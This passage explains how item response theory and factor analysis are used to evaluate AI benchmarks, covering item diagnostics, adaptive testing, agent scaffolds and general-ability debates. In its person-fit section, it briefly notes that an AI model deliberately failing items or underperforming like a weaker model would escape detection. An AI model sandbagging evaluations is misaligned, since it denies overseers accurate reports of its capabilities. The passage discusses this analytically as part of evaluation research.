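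The information formula squares discrimination, so an item with a discrimination of 2 provides as much information as four items with a discrimination of 1, if their difficulty matches the test-taker's ability. If the item is 3 units too easy, it provides only 0.010 units of information, less than the 0.045 from an equally easy item with a discrimination of 1, because its curve has flattened out. Guessing also reduces information. A 0.25 chance of guessing the answer lowers the information from an item of matching difficulty and a discrimination of 1 from 0.25 to 0.15, which raises the standard error of the 100-item test from 0.20 to 0.26.

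IRT can spread out the top scores on a saturated benchmark, but this can make the models look easier to tell apart than they are. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) analysed 77 AI models' responses to 1,000 adversarial prompts written by people. Sixty-seven of the models responded safely more than 95% of the time, yet their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Much of this spread arises because the ability scale stretches the last few percentage points. If the items were all alike, with discriminations of 1, the standard error would be 0.16 for a model with 957 safe responses but 1.0 for one with 999, whose estimate depends on a single unsafe response.

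Estimated difficulties also show where on the difficulty scale a benchmark has few items. Sun and colleagues fitted Rasch models to 25 benchmarks and rescaled the difficulties to run from 0 to 1. On ten of the benchmarks, the items would have to move by an average of at least a tenth of the range to be evenly spread. They also wrote three new items for each benchmark to fill its largest gaps, which reduced the combined width of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39%. They argue that a benchmark can miss progress that falls entirely within such a gap. Under the Rasch model, however, greater ability raises the chance of success on every item, so progress confined to a narrow band of difficulty would be a sign that the Rasch model doesn't fit.

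### Finding bad items

A good item's curve rises with ability. If the curve is flat, the item provides almost no information, and if it falls, something is probably wrong. AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, has an item that asks in heavy slang for a character who is a "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur", where "bird" means a woman. The item tests whether AI models will produce a negative stereotype. Models that misunderstood the slang and wrote about actual birds got better marks than those that understood it.

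*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) found this item with a statistical screen. Under the Rasch model, success on any two items should be positively correlated across test takers, because it depends on the same ability. The screen therefore picks out items whose correlations with the others are unusually low or negative. Reviewers, including doctors and a native speaker of Thai, checked the 50 most suspicious items from each of nine benchmarks. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 84% of those items had flaws.

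Some of the faults were in the grading. On one item from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the grader accepted "$7" but marked "$7.00" wrong. Someone who checked only the question and the answer key would have missed this, since both were correct. The screen can also flag a good item, which may correlate poorly with the rest because it requires a different skill. Deleting such an item would make the benchmark look more one-dimensional than the work it represents, so a person needs to review each flagged item.

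IRT can also suggest what kind of fault an item has. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted the four-parameter model to 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. They trained two neural networks together, one to estimate the abilities of 12 AI models and the other to estimate the four properties of each item. Many items had unusually high guessing floors, so even weak models tended to pass them. The researchers suggest that some of these items had leaked into training data, although an easy format or a clue in the wording could have the same effect. They attribute the low ceilings common in two science benchmarks, TheoremQA and GPQA Diamond, to vague or underspecified questions.

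Zhou and colleagues' estimates also helped with choosing items. When they ranked only the stronger AI models, the ranking from the full set of items agreed poorly with rankings based on human preferences, with a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.24. Using only the 1,000 most informative items raised the correlation to 0.90. These values fit a comparison of seven models, in which case the number of pairs ranked in the same order rose from 13 to 20 out of 21. The improvement is large, but the sample is very small. The diagnoses of individual items are even less certain, because each item's four properties were estimated from 12 right-or-wrong answers.

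### Choosing items for each test taker

An item is most informative when its difficulty is near the test taker's ability, so a strong and a weak AI model should take different items. Computerised adaptive testing, which examiners have long used with people, selects items to suit each test taker. The software starts with a guess at the ability, picks the item with the most information at that level, marks the answer and updates the estimate before picking again. The next item is usually harder after a right answer and easier after a wrong one. The test ends after a set number of items or when the standard error is small enough. Percentages are nearly useless for comparing test takers, since a well-targeted Rasch test leads all of them towards 50%. Ability estimates can still be compared because they take account of which items each test taker faced.

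The first well-known attempts to shorten language model benchmarks with IRT, tinyBenchmarks in 2024 and metabench in 2025, gave every model the same small selection of items. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) made the selection adaptive in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*. They fitted a two-parameter IRT model for each of six benchmarks, using the results of 102 language models. They then tested six other language models, using between 61 and 94 versions of each saved during training.

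They measured validity as the error in predicting a language model's rank on one benchmark from its score on another meant to test the same capability. They also measured how much scores fluctuated between successive saved versions of a model, relative to the overall change during training. Lower is better for both measures.

| Method | Rank error, 10 items | Rank error, 500 items | Fluctuation, 10 items | Fluctuation, 500 items |
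|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, percentage right | 20.0 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 10.2 |
| Random items, IRT ability | 14.1 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| Adaptive items, IRT ability | 10.1 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 4.9 |

The second row uses IRT only to score the answers, and the third also uses it to choose the items. Scoring accounts for more than half of the improvement in rank error on the ten-item test and nearly all of the small one at 500 items. Adaptive selection accounts for most of the reduction in score fluctuation on the longer test. With a fixed selection of 100 items, tinyBenchmarks predicted ranks well but fluctuated more (30.5) than 100 random items (19.8) or 100 adaptive items (6.1).

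The adaptive method also mostly avoided mislabelled items, because they tend to have low discrimination. Using an existing list of errors in MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, Hofmann and colleagues counted an average of 0.75 mislabelled items in a random test of 100 items and 0.01 in an adaptive one. When they let the test stop at a chosen precision, it used about 20 items for one language model early in its training and more than 80 midway through.

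These experiments used fairly small language models on question-and-answer tests, but Bulut found similar savings for coding agents, where a full run can cost hundreds of dollars. After 25 adaptively chosen tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the predicted share of tasks solved differed from the full result by an average of 3.2 percentage points. With 25 random tasks, the average error was 4.8 points using IRT and 7.0 points using the plain percentage solved.

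Adaptive testing depends on good difficulty estimates, which can become outdated as AI models improve. If no model in the original data solved a group of items, the fitted curves can't show which of them are harder. A much stronger model will soon reach those items, and the test will then have no sound basis for choosing among them. Hofmann and colleagues recommend updating the estimates regularly. Even with better data, the method tends to skip items that would reveal an unusual strength or weakness elsewhere, because it favours those that discriminate well on one chosen ability.

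### Answers that don't fit

A bad item shows up as an odd column in the response matrix, and person-fit statistics detect odd rows, which are test takers with unusual patterns of answers. Suppose a test has four items of discrimination 1, with difficulties of −2, −1, 1 and 2, and two test takers each get two right.

| Test taker | Items passed | Total | Estimated ability | Chance of this row | *l<sub>z</sub>* |
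|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | the two easy ones | 2 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.9 |
| Second | the two hard ones | 2 | 0 | 0.001 | −4.5 |

The second row is about 400 times less probable than the first. The most widely used person-fit statistic, *l<sub>z</sub>*, puts a row's probability on a standard scale. It takes the logarithm of the probability, subtracts the value expected at that ability and divides by the standard deviation. A large negative value means the answers are surprising for anyone with that ability.

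According to *Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026), researchers use such statistics to detect fraud in educational tests and careless answers in surveys. An AI model might produce an odd row because it memorised some of the hard items, deliberately failed easy ones, or simply has an unusual mix of skills. The statistic cannot distinguish these explanations. It also misses a model that deliberately underperforms in the way a weaker model would, because the result is an ordinary row with a lower ability.

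The statistician Snijders showed in 2001 that *l<sub>z</sub>* doesn't follow a standard bell curve when ability is estimated from the same answers, though many users had set the threshold for suspicion as if it did. Analysts can correct the formula, or set the threshold from the answers of test takers they have no reason to suspect.

### From one ability to several

All the methods so far use a single θ. They can make that number more precise and show where it fails, but they don't turn it into a profile of separate skills. A single ability can hide a difference in skills, as the arithmetic and recall example in the previous section showed.

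Hofmann and colleagues tested six models, including Amber-6.7B, which becomes less truthful during training, and its score on the TruthfulQA benchmark falls. When they fitted a single ability to all six benchmarks together, Amber's estimated ability rose. The fit gave the most weight to the TruthfulQA items that followed the general trend, which hid the decline. For detecting that decline, the more sophisticated IRT estimate was worse than a plain score on each benchmark.

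A multidimensional model gives each test taker several abilities. With two, the chance of success on item *j* is

*P*(*x<sub>j</sub>* = 1) = σ(*a*<sub>*j*1</sub>θ<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>*j*2</sub>θ<sub>2</sub> − *b<sub>j</sub>*)

An arithmetic item might have discriminations of 1 and 0, a recall item 0 and 1, and a word problem positive values for both. A higher *b<sub>j</sub>* still makes an item harder, but *b<sub>j</sub>* no longer marks a single ability at which the chance of a correct answer is 0.5. In this form of the model, strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. If an item has discriminations of 1 and 1, a test taker with abilities of 2 and 0 has the same chance of answering it correctly as one with abilities of 0 and 2. That would be unrealistic for a task that requires both skills.

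The fitted abilities don't come with names, and the answers alone can't determine what they are. We can rewrite the first part of the formula as

*a*<sub>*j*1</sub>θ<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>*j*2</sub>θ<sub>2</sub> = ½(*a*<sub>*j*1</sub> + *a*<sub>*j*2</sub>)(θ<sub>1</sub> + θ<sub>2</sub>) + ½(*a*<sub>*j*1</sub> − *a*<sub>*j*2</sub>)(θ<sub>1</sub> − θ<sub>2</sub>)

One analyst could report abilities in arithmetic and recall while another reports an overall level and a leaning towards arithmetic, and both would make identical predictions for every answer. To choose between such descriptions, analysts have to add assumptions, such as stating in advance that certain items require no recall.

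Measuring more abilities may also add nothing. When Hofmann and colleagues fitted two to five abilities within each benchmark, the fit did not consistently improve. This doesn't contradict the Amber-6.7B case, where the problem came from combining different benchmarks. The items within a benchmark may be similar enough for one ability to suffice, or the AI models may not differ in ways that would reveal a second.

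### Is it the model or the software around it?

A different extension keeps a single ability but asks where it comes from. A coding agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and instructions and decides when to try again. Leaderboards usually score the combination. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, treated an agent's ability as the sum of a language model's ability and a scaffold's ability. Bulut added a third term for the particular pair:

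*P*(agent solves task *j*) = σ(μ<sub>model</sub> + γ<sub>scaffold</sub> + δ<sub>pair</sub> − *b<sub>j</sub>*)

Psychometricians call this an explanatory model because it relates abilities or difficulties to known features of the test takers or items. The pair term accounts for a scaffold suiting one language model better than another. It also absorbs chance variation between runs and differences missing from the labels, such as a newer version of the scaffold.

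Across all 166 runs on SWE-bench Verified, Bulut attributed 53% of the variance in ability to the language model, 38% to the scaffold and 9% to the particular pairing of the two. These shares are unreliable because 93 of the 111 language models appeared in only one scaffold. If a language model and a scaffold have only run together, their effects can't be separated. Bulut therefore repeated the analysis on the 35 runs in which every language model appeared in at least two scaffolds and every scaffold was used with at least two language models.

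| Data | Runs | Language model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all runs | 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, overlapping runs | 35 | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all runs | 143 | 88% | 8% | 4% |

Because so few runs overlap, the scaffold's share on SWE-bench Verified could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%. The results from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks done in a computer terminal, are more reliable because far more of its language models ran in several scaffolds. Both benchmarks suggest that the choice of language model matters much more than the choice of scaffold. Neither result establishes causation, because the teams that submitted the runs chose the model and scaffold together.

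Ge and colleagues found that adding the two abilities predicted results well. Bulut's tests reject strict addition on both benchmarks, but the departure is small on average, though it can still matter for a particular agent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result among the overlapping runs, 53%, in a scaffold from the company EPAM, but GPT-4o solved only 26% of the tasks in that scaffold, compared with 38% to 39% in two others.

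The breakdown is more useful for explanation than for prediction. On SWE-bench Verified, the fitted model's predictions for combinations left out of the fitting were off by 7.4 percentage points on average, while averaging the same language model's other runs gave an error of 7.2 points. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the fitted model did slightly better than that average, with an error of 4.1 points against 4.9.

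The same approach can explain why some tasks are harder than others. Ge and colleagues predicted the difficulty of new tasks from the problem statement, the surrounding code, the tests and a reference solution. When they compared a random success with a random failure on SWE-bench Verified, their method had rated the success as more likely 84% of the time, compared with 72% for a method that used only each agent's average success rate. Their method was less accurate on entirely new benchmarks.

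In Bulut's equation, the three parts still add up to one ability for each agent, and a better scaffold raises the log-odds of success by the same amount on every task. If a scaffold improved performance on long tasks but hurt it on short ones, the equation would show only the average effect. An analyst would need a term that lets the scaffold's effect vary with task length, or a separate ability for each kind of task, to detect the difference.

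## How closely do benchmark scores agree with one another?

Separate scores for separate abilities are useful only if models differ in their relative strengths. If the same models lead on every benchmark, one score describes them almost as well as many. Epoch AI measured this agreement with rank correlations, which compare the order of the models on two benchmarks and ignore the size of the gaps between their scores. Across 17 benchmarks, the median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore predicts its rank on a coding test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

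These figures are rough, because some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common. Even if two benchmarks were unrelated, their rankings of five models would have a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. Including a wide range of models also raises the correlations. One of the benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

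The correlation between two benchmarks can depend strongly on how much the tested models differ in general ability. Suppose each score is the sum of a general ability with variance *G* and an unrelated part, specific to the test, with variance *U*. Two tests then correlate at *G*/(*G* + *U*). Let *U* be 1. Among models released over many years, *G* might be 4, which gives a correlation of 0.8. Among this year's leading models, *G* might be only 0.25, and the same two tests would correlate at 0.2.

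### Components and factors

Seventeen benchmarks have 136 correlations between them, too many to interpret one by one. Principal component analysis condenses them. It finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most across models, then the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If we put every score on a scale with variance 1 and make the squared weights add up to 1, the variance of a weighted sum is

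Σ<sub>*i*</sub> Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *w<sub>i</sub>w<sub>j</sub>r<sub>ij</sub>*

where *r<sub>ij</sub>* is the correlation between tests *i* and *j*. Take two invented mathematics tests and two coding tests. Tests of the same subject correlate at 0.9, and tests of different subjects at 0.7.

| Component | Weights (maths, maths, coding, coding) | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall level | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 3.3 | 82.5% |
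| Maths versus coding | 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.5 | 12.5% |
| Difference between the maths tests | 0.71, −0.71, 0, 0 | 0.1 | 2.5% |
| Difference between the coding tests | 0, 0, 0.71, −0.71 | 0.1 | 2.5% |

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied this method to the data behind Epoch's index. The first component captured about half of the variance. All its weights were positive, and the twelve largest were between 0.19 and 0.30, so the component was close to a plain average.

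Some components are large by chance, so analysts use parallel analysis to decide which to keep. They generate many random tables of the same size as the real one and keep a component only if it is larger than the corresponding component in nearly all the random tables. The threshold depends heavily on the number of models. With unrelated tests and unlimited models, every component would have a variance of 1. The largest typically reaches about 1.3 with 12 unrelated tests and 591 models, and about 3.6 with 27 unrelated tests and 29 models.

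By this rule, Epoch AI found one clear component and a borderline second one. The second had positive weights on tests of operating a computer and doing office tasks, and negative weights on tests of video, visual physics and very hard mathematics. The author showed it to a colleague, who recognised Anthropic's Claude in it. The models' scores supported his impression, and the component was nicknamed "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude and the five lowest all came from OpenAI.

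Principal components mix what the tests share with what is specific to each test, including measurement error. Factor analysis separates the two, which is why *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) uses it to study language models. With one factor *f*, the score on test *j* is *λ<sub>j</sub>f* + *u<sub>j</sub>*, where *λ<sub>j</sub>* is the loading and *u<sub>j</sub>* is unrelated to the other tests. If ten tests all correlate at 0.7, the factor accounts for 70% of the variance and the first principal component for 73%. With only three such tests, the factor still accounts for 70%, but the component accounts for 80%.

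*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports a factor analysis of 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks, taken from Artificial Analysis. Parallel analysis supported keeping one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76, which is a strong result, but a loading of 0.76 still leaves 42% of a benchmark's variance unexplained by the factor.

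### Earlier studies

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), one of the first such studies, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. The researchers analysed 29 models, mostly GPT-3 and its contemporaries, on 27 tasks from Stanford's HELM project. They found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text) and reasoning. Together these explained 82% of the variance (33%, 31% and 17%). The factors fit the data poorly, as the researchers expected with so few models, but a Bayesian analysis grouped the tasks similarly.

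Burnell and colleagues' data don't rule out a large general dimension. The 27 tasks had an average correlation of 0.56, and the first principal component explains at least as much of the variance as an equally weighted sum of the scores would, which here is (1 + 26 × 0.56)/27, or about 58%. They reported smaller shares because they rotated the factors, redistributing the same explained variance so that each task depended mainly on one factor. The rotated factors still correlated with one another, at 0.22 to 0.51.

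Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with 3,862 models and removed near-duplicates until 591 remained. Across these models, scores on 12 tests had an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for typical tests of human ability. Part of the difference may arise because the AI tests are longer, and longer tests have less measurement error. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63.

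Parallel analysis suggested a single factor, but models with one and two factors both fitted badly. Ilić and Gignac got an acceptable fit only with a general factor, a narrower factor for knowledge and reading, and extra links between three pairs of very similar tests. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variance.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analysed the scores of 77 base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, on eight benchmarks in order to predict results on new tasks. The first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variance in scores, and the first three together explained about 97%. The first was roughly an average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflected coding.

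### Six structures for one leaderboard

These studies mostly use the data to determine which tests belong together. In confirmatory factor analysis, researchers instead specify a structure in advance and check how well it reproduces the observed correlations. Hardy and colleagues compared six structures using 4,287 entries from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face. Its six benchmarks cover general knowledge, graduate-level science, mathematics, instruction-following and two kinds of reasoning. They contain more than 20,000 items, so the researchers drew a small sample from each benchmark, fitted all six structures, and repeated the process 400 times.

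As noted earlier, their results favour the bifactor model. For AI model *i* and item *j* in benchmark *k*, its equation is

*y<sub>ij</sub>* = *λ<sub>j</sub>g<sub>i</sub>* + *κ<sub>j</sub>s<sub>ik</sub>* + *e<sub>ij</sub>*

Here *g* is the general factor, *s<sub>k</sub>* is a factor that affects only benchmark *k*, and *e* is what remains. The factors are uncorrelated. If every item loads 0.6 on the general factor and 0.4 on its benchmark's factor, two items from different benchmarks correlate at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and two from the same benchmark correlate at 0.36 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

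The table gives three measures of how well each structure reproduces the correlations. RMSEA measures misfit relative to the structure's complexity, and values up to 0.06 usually count as good. CFI measures the improvement over assuming that no items correlate, and should be at least 0.95. SRMR is the typical gap between predicted and observed correlations, and should be at most 0.08. The last column is the chance that, among answers left out of the fitting, the structure rates a random right answer as more likely to be right than a random wrong one.

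| Structure | RMSEA | CFI | SRMR | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate, unrelated factor for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.90 |
| A general factor that acts through benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| Correlated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.95 |
| Bifactor with correlated benchmark factors | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.77 |

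Treating the benchmarks as unrelated clearly fails, and a single general factor does much better. The bifactor model improves on both and predicts well. The more flexible version in the last row fits the correlations better but predicts worse, a sign of overfitting. The bifactor model meets the usual standard only on RMSEA, though Hardy and colleagues argue that fixed cut-offs come from much smaller data sets and shouldn't decide the matter. Their results make it the best compromise among the six candidates, but don't show that it describes the data fully.

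Bifactor models can also fit well simply because they are flexible. To check this, the researchers randomly shuffled the items among the benchmarks and refitted the models. The bifactor model's CFI fell by only 0.05, to 0.80, still above the 0.76 for one general factor. Nearly half of its advantage over the single-factor model therefore remained when the items were grouped at random.

Some items were also still related after the researchers accounted for all the factors, which violates local independence. One possible cause is a shared artefact, such as a required answer format that some models handle badly on several benchmarks. None of the six structures fully captured the links between items from different benchmarks.

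In a separate analysis, Hardy and colleagues split the variance in benchmark scores by source. Differences in difficulty between benchmarks accounted for 43%, the contributor for 8.6%, the model's architecture for 4.2% and its type of tuning for 1.9%. "Contributor" here means the account that submitted the model, together with some information about its availability. If we exclude benchmark difficulty, which affects every model, the contributor's share rises to about 15%. This share isn't necessarily error, because contributors differ in their training data, computing power and methods.

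Finally, they ranked the models by the general factor, adjusting for size, tuning and contributor. About 83% of pairs kept their order, and roughly 90% of the top tenth stayed in the top tenth, but only one model from the top 1% stayed in the top 1%. The adjustments may explain part of that turnover, because they pull each estimate towards what is normal for similar models. A small model with an exceptional score will therefore drop even if the score is deserved.

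### Why the counts differ

| Study | Models | Data | Largest dimension | Dimensions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 tasks | 33% after rotation | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 tests | 66% | 1 general, 1 narrower |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 benchmarks | nearly 80% | 3 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% | 1 |
| Hardy and colleagues | 4,287 | items from 6 benchmarks | not comparable | 1 general, 6 specific |

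The choice of benchmarks explains some of the disagreement, because a study can't find an ability that none of its tests require. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the first component explains 90% of the variance for 19 models on five benchmarks. One of the five was the coding test HumanEval, which correlated at only 0.04 with MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge that was not included. The first component would have explained less of the variance if the battery had included more tests that correlated this weakly with each other.

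The figure can be even higher when the tasks cover a narrow subject. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports 95% for ten models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. But the analysis standardised the columns of a table with 23 rows and ten columns. If the columns are the models, the 95% measures how similarly the models' scores vary from task to task, not how similarly the tasks rank the models.

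Missing scores are another problem, since few models have scores on every benchmark. Epoch AI filled each gap using the five most similar models, which tends to make a table look more regular than it is. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, but only 23% of the model-benchmark pairs had a score. They therefore also analysed the largest blocks of the table with no gaps, where two factors explained more than 90% of the variance. This avoids estimated scores but favours popular models and benchmarks.

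Whether researchers analyse total scores or single items can matter even more. Suppose two benchmarks have 100 items each, and any two of the 200 items correlate at 0.2. The first component of the items explains 20% of their variance. But the two total scores correlate at 0.96, and their first component explains 98% of their variance, because adding up the items averages out most of what is peculiar to each item. Item data can also reveal dimensions within a benchmark. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explained almost 70% of the variance in a response matrix, but up to three factors passed parallel analysis.

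The number of factors also depends on the rule used to count them. Parallel analysis led to one factor in Ilić and Gignac's data and to five in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). This method can miss real factors when the first is very large. With 12 tests, the components' variances add up to 12. If the first component accounts for 9, only 3 is left for the other eleven. A real ability with a variance of 1 would then fall below the chance level of about 1.2, so parallel analysis would miss it. Ilić and Gignac note that the method gives the wrong number of factors in roughly a quarter of cases.

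### What the first component leaves out

A component that explains little of the variance can still reflect large differences between models. In the invented example with two mathematics and two coding tests, the maths-versus-coding component explains only 12.5% of the variance. Yet the gap between a model's average scores in mathematics and coding has a standard deviation of 0.71, compared with 0.91 for its overall average. If scores on tests of the same subject differ only because of measurement error, 80% of the variance in that gap is real. Parallel analysis would still discard the component, because its variance of 0.5 is below 1.

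A more direct test is to predict unseen scores, because using the second dimension would make the predictions worse if it were noise. Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid some of the scores in their table and predicted them from the rest, and the error was lowest with two dimensions. Ruan and colleagues got their best results with three dimensions in most experiments. When they predicted how well models would do as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, the programming test received a large weight, so an overall average would have hidden some useful information.

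The smaller dimensions can also respond differently to training. Among the 29 models that Burnell and colleagues studied, those trained to follow instructions tended to have higher reasoning scores (a correlation of 0.44) but lower language modelling scores (−0.50). These effects would partly cancel if the scores were averaged.

Some tests correlate only weakly with the general dimension. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a version of Raven's matrices, a human intelligence test that involves completing patterns of shapes. Scores on the picture version correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, but at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another test of abstract patterns. The second figure comes from six models, so it is only weak evidence that both tests measure something the average misses.

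However, not everything outside the general factor is worth measuring. In Hardy and colleagues' bifactor model, the factor specific to instruction following had a reliability of 0.68, and the one specific to mathematics had 0.62. The factors specific to the other four benchmarks had reliabilities below 0.3, so most of the variation in their estimates was error with so few items.

The remainder also matters more for some decisions than for others. Zeng and Papailiopoulos' two-dimensional method predicted a model's missing scores from its known ones with a median error of 4.6 points. That is accurate enough to help a developer decide which tests to run, but may be too imprecise to rank two leading models, whose scores could differ by less. A predicted score also doesn't show which items a model would fail, and the researchers cite finding these failures as one reason to keep running the benchmarks.

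## Does a general factor show that models have one general ability?

A general factor shows that models which do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, but it doesn't show why. Psychologists distinguish between psychometric *g*, a factor computed from people's test scores, and psychological *g*, a real capacity that causes those scores to rise and fall together. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) describes psychometric *g* as well established and psychological *g* as controversial. The same distinction applies to AI, so one can accept the large general factors in the previous section without believing that a single ability produces them.

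Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do at tasks that look unrelated, and a developer that improves this ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many abilities that each take separate work to improve, and developers do that work because customers want models that can do many things.

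The history of AI has examples of both. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models, by contrast, learned only to predict the next piece of text, yet they beat specialised systems at many language tasks. The difference matters for forecasts because, in a contingent world, AI would keep improving in every area only as long as developers could afford to work on all of them.

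### Why correlations can't decide

In the deep world, scores follow the one-factor equation from the previous section. The factor is model *i*'s general ability, *g<sub>i</sub>*, and the model's score on benchmark *j* is

*x<sub>ij</sub>* = *λ<sub>j</sub>g<sub>i</sub>* + *u<sub>ij</sub>*

Now suppose instead that the skills are separate, but that a developer with a large budget spends more on each of them. If *m<sub>i</sub>* is the money spent on model *i*, its score is

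*x<sub>ij</sub>* = *λ<sub>j</sub>m<sub>i</sub>* + *u<sub>ij</sub>*

If all quantities are standardized, benchmarks *j* and *k* correlate at *λ<sub>j</sub>λ<sub>k</sub>* in both cases, so an analyst who has only the scores would extract the same factor, with the same loadings and fit. The factor has a real common cause in both cases, but in the second that cause is a company's budget, not an ability of the model. Only an intervention can distinguish the two cases. If a developer put extra effort into coding alone, scores in other areas would rise in the deep world but not in the contingent one.

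Epoch AI takes its "Claudiness" component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. But Spearman's theory also allowed for abilities specific to each test, so a second component is compatible with a strong common cause. Epoch AI suggests that developers' heavy spending on specialised training data might be stronger evidence, since they would need less of this data if skills transferred freely. This is also uncertain, because training on specialised data could improve other skills too.

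### Three explanations from human testing

Spearman attributed *g* to a common cause, which he called mental energy. Later researchers proposed the speed of information processing, working memory or brain size instead. All of these seem to matter for intelligence, but none is generally accepted as the single source of *g*.

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson saw as early as 1914 that the data didn't require a general factor, according to Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009), in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*. He imagined the mind as a large collection of small, unrelated elements, later called bonds. Each test draws on a sample of them, and two tests correlate because their samples overlap. If one test uses a random share *p* of the bonds and another a share *q*, they have a share *pq* in common, and their correlation is

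*pq* / √(*pq*) = √*p* × √*q*

For example, tests that use 64% and 49% of the bonds correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, which is a product of two loadings, as in Spearman's model. The correlations between school subjects that Spearman studied therefore fit Thomson's theory as well as Spearman's. *Measuring mental capacity*, a later comparison of the two models, finds them statistically indistinguishable, although they imply very different things about how the brain works.

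Critics of the bonds theory point out that some very narrow tests have high loadings on *g*, though one would expect them to use few bonds. Some tests with little obvious in common correlate strongly, while scores for repeating digits forwards correlate only modestly with scores for repeating them backwards. Brain damage can also destroy one specific ability and spare the rest. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, question how robust these findings are. Tredoux (2025), in *A gaggle of g's*, objects that the theory merely restates Spearman's ideas from another starting point. He notes that Thomson did not offer bonds as an account of how the mind physically works.

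Some overlap of this kind seems likely in AI benchmarks. A mathematics test and a coding test may both require a model to follow instructions, keep track of intermediate results and give its answer in a set format. Scores on the two tests would then correlate even if mathematical and coding skill had nothing else in common.

The third explanation, mutualism, is that mental abilities may support one another as a child develops. A better memory makes it easier to learn good strategies, and good strategies make memory more efficient. This could produce a general factor without a common cause or overlapping tests. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues borrowed the idea from ecology. If some lakes have cleaner water, more plants and more fish than others, a factor analysis would yield a general factor of lake quality, but biologists would look for how each part of the ecosystem helps the others.

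In their equation, ability *x<sub>i</sub>* grows at the rate

d*x<sub>i</sub>*/d*t* = *a<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *x<sub>i</sub>*/*K<sub>i</sub>*) + *a<sub>i</sub>* Σ *M<sub>ij</sub>x<sub>j</sub>x<sub>i</sub>*/*K<sub>i</sub>*

Here *a<sub>i</sub>* is the speed of growth, *K<sub>i</sub>* is the level the ability would reach by itself, and *M<sub>ij</sub>* is the help it gets from ability *j*. Growth stops when

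*x<sub>i</sub>* = *K<sub>i</sub>* + Σ *M<sub>ij</sub>x<sub>j</sub>*

If two abilities help each other with a strength of 0.3, and their limits *K* are equally variable and uncorrelated across people, solving the two equations gives *x*<sub>1</sub> = (*K*<sub>1</sub> + 0.3*K*<sub>2</sub>)/0.91, and the same for *x*<sub>2</sub> with the limits swapped. Each adult ability depends partly on the other's limit, so the two correlate at 2 × 0.3 / (1 + 0.3²) = 0.55. According to the 2017 paper, when every pair of abilities interacts equally strongly, mutualism implies exactly the same pattern of variances and correlations as a single factor with equal loadings.

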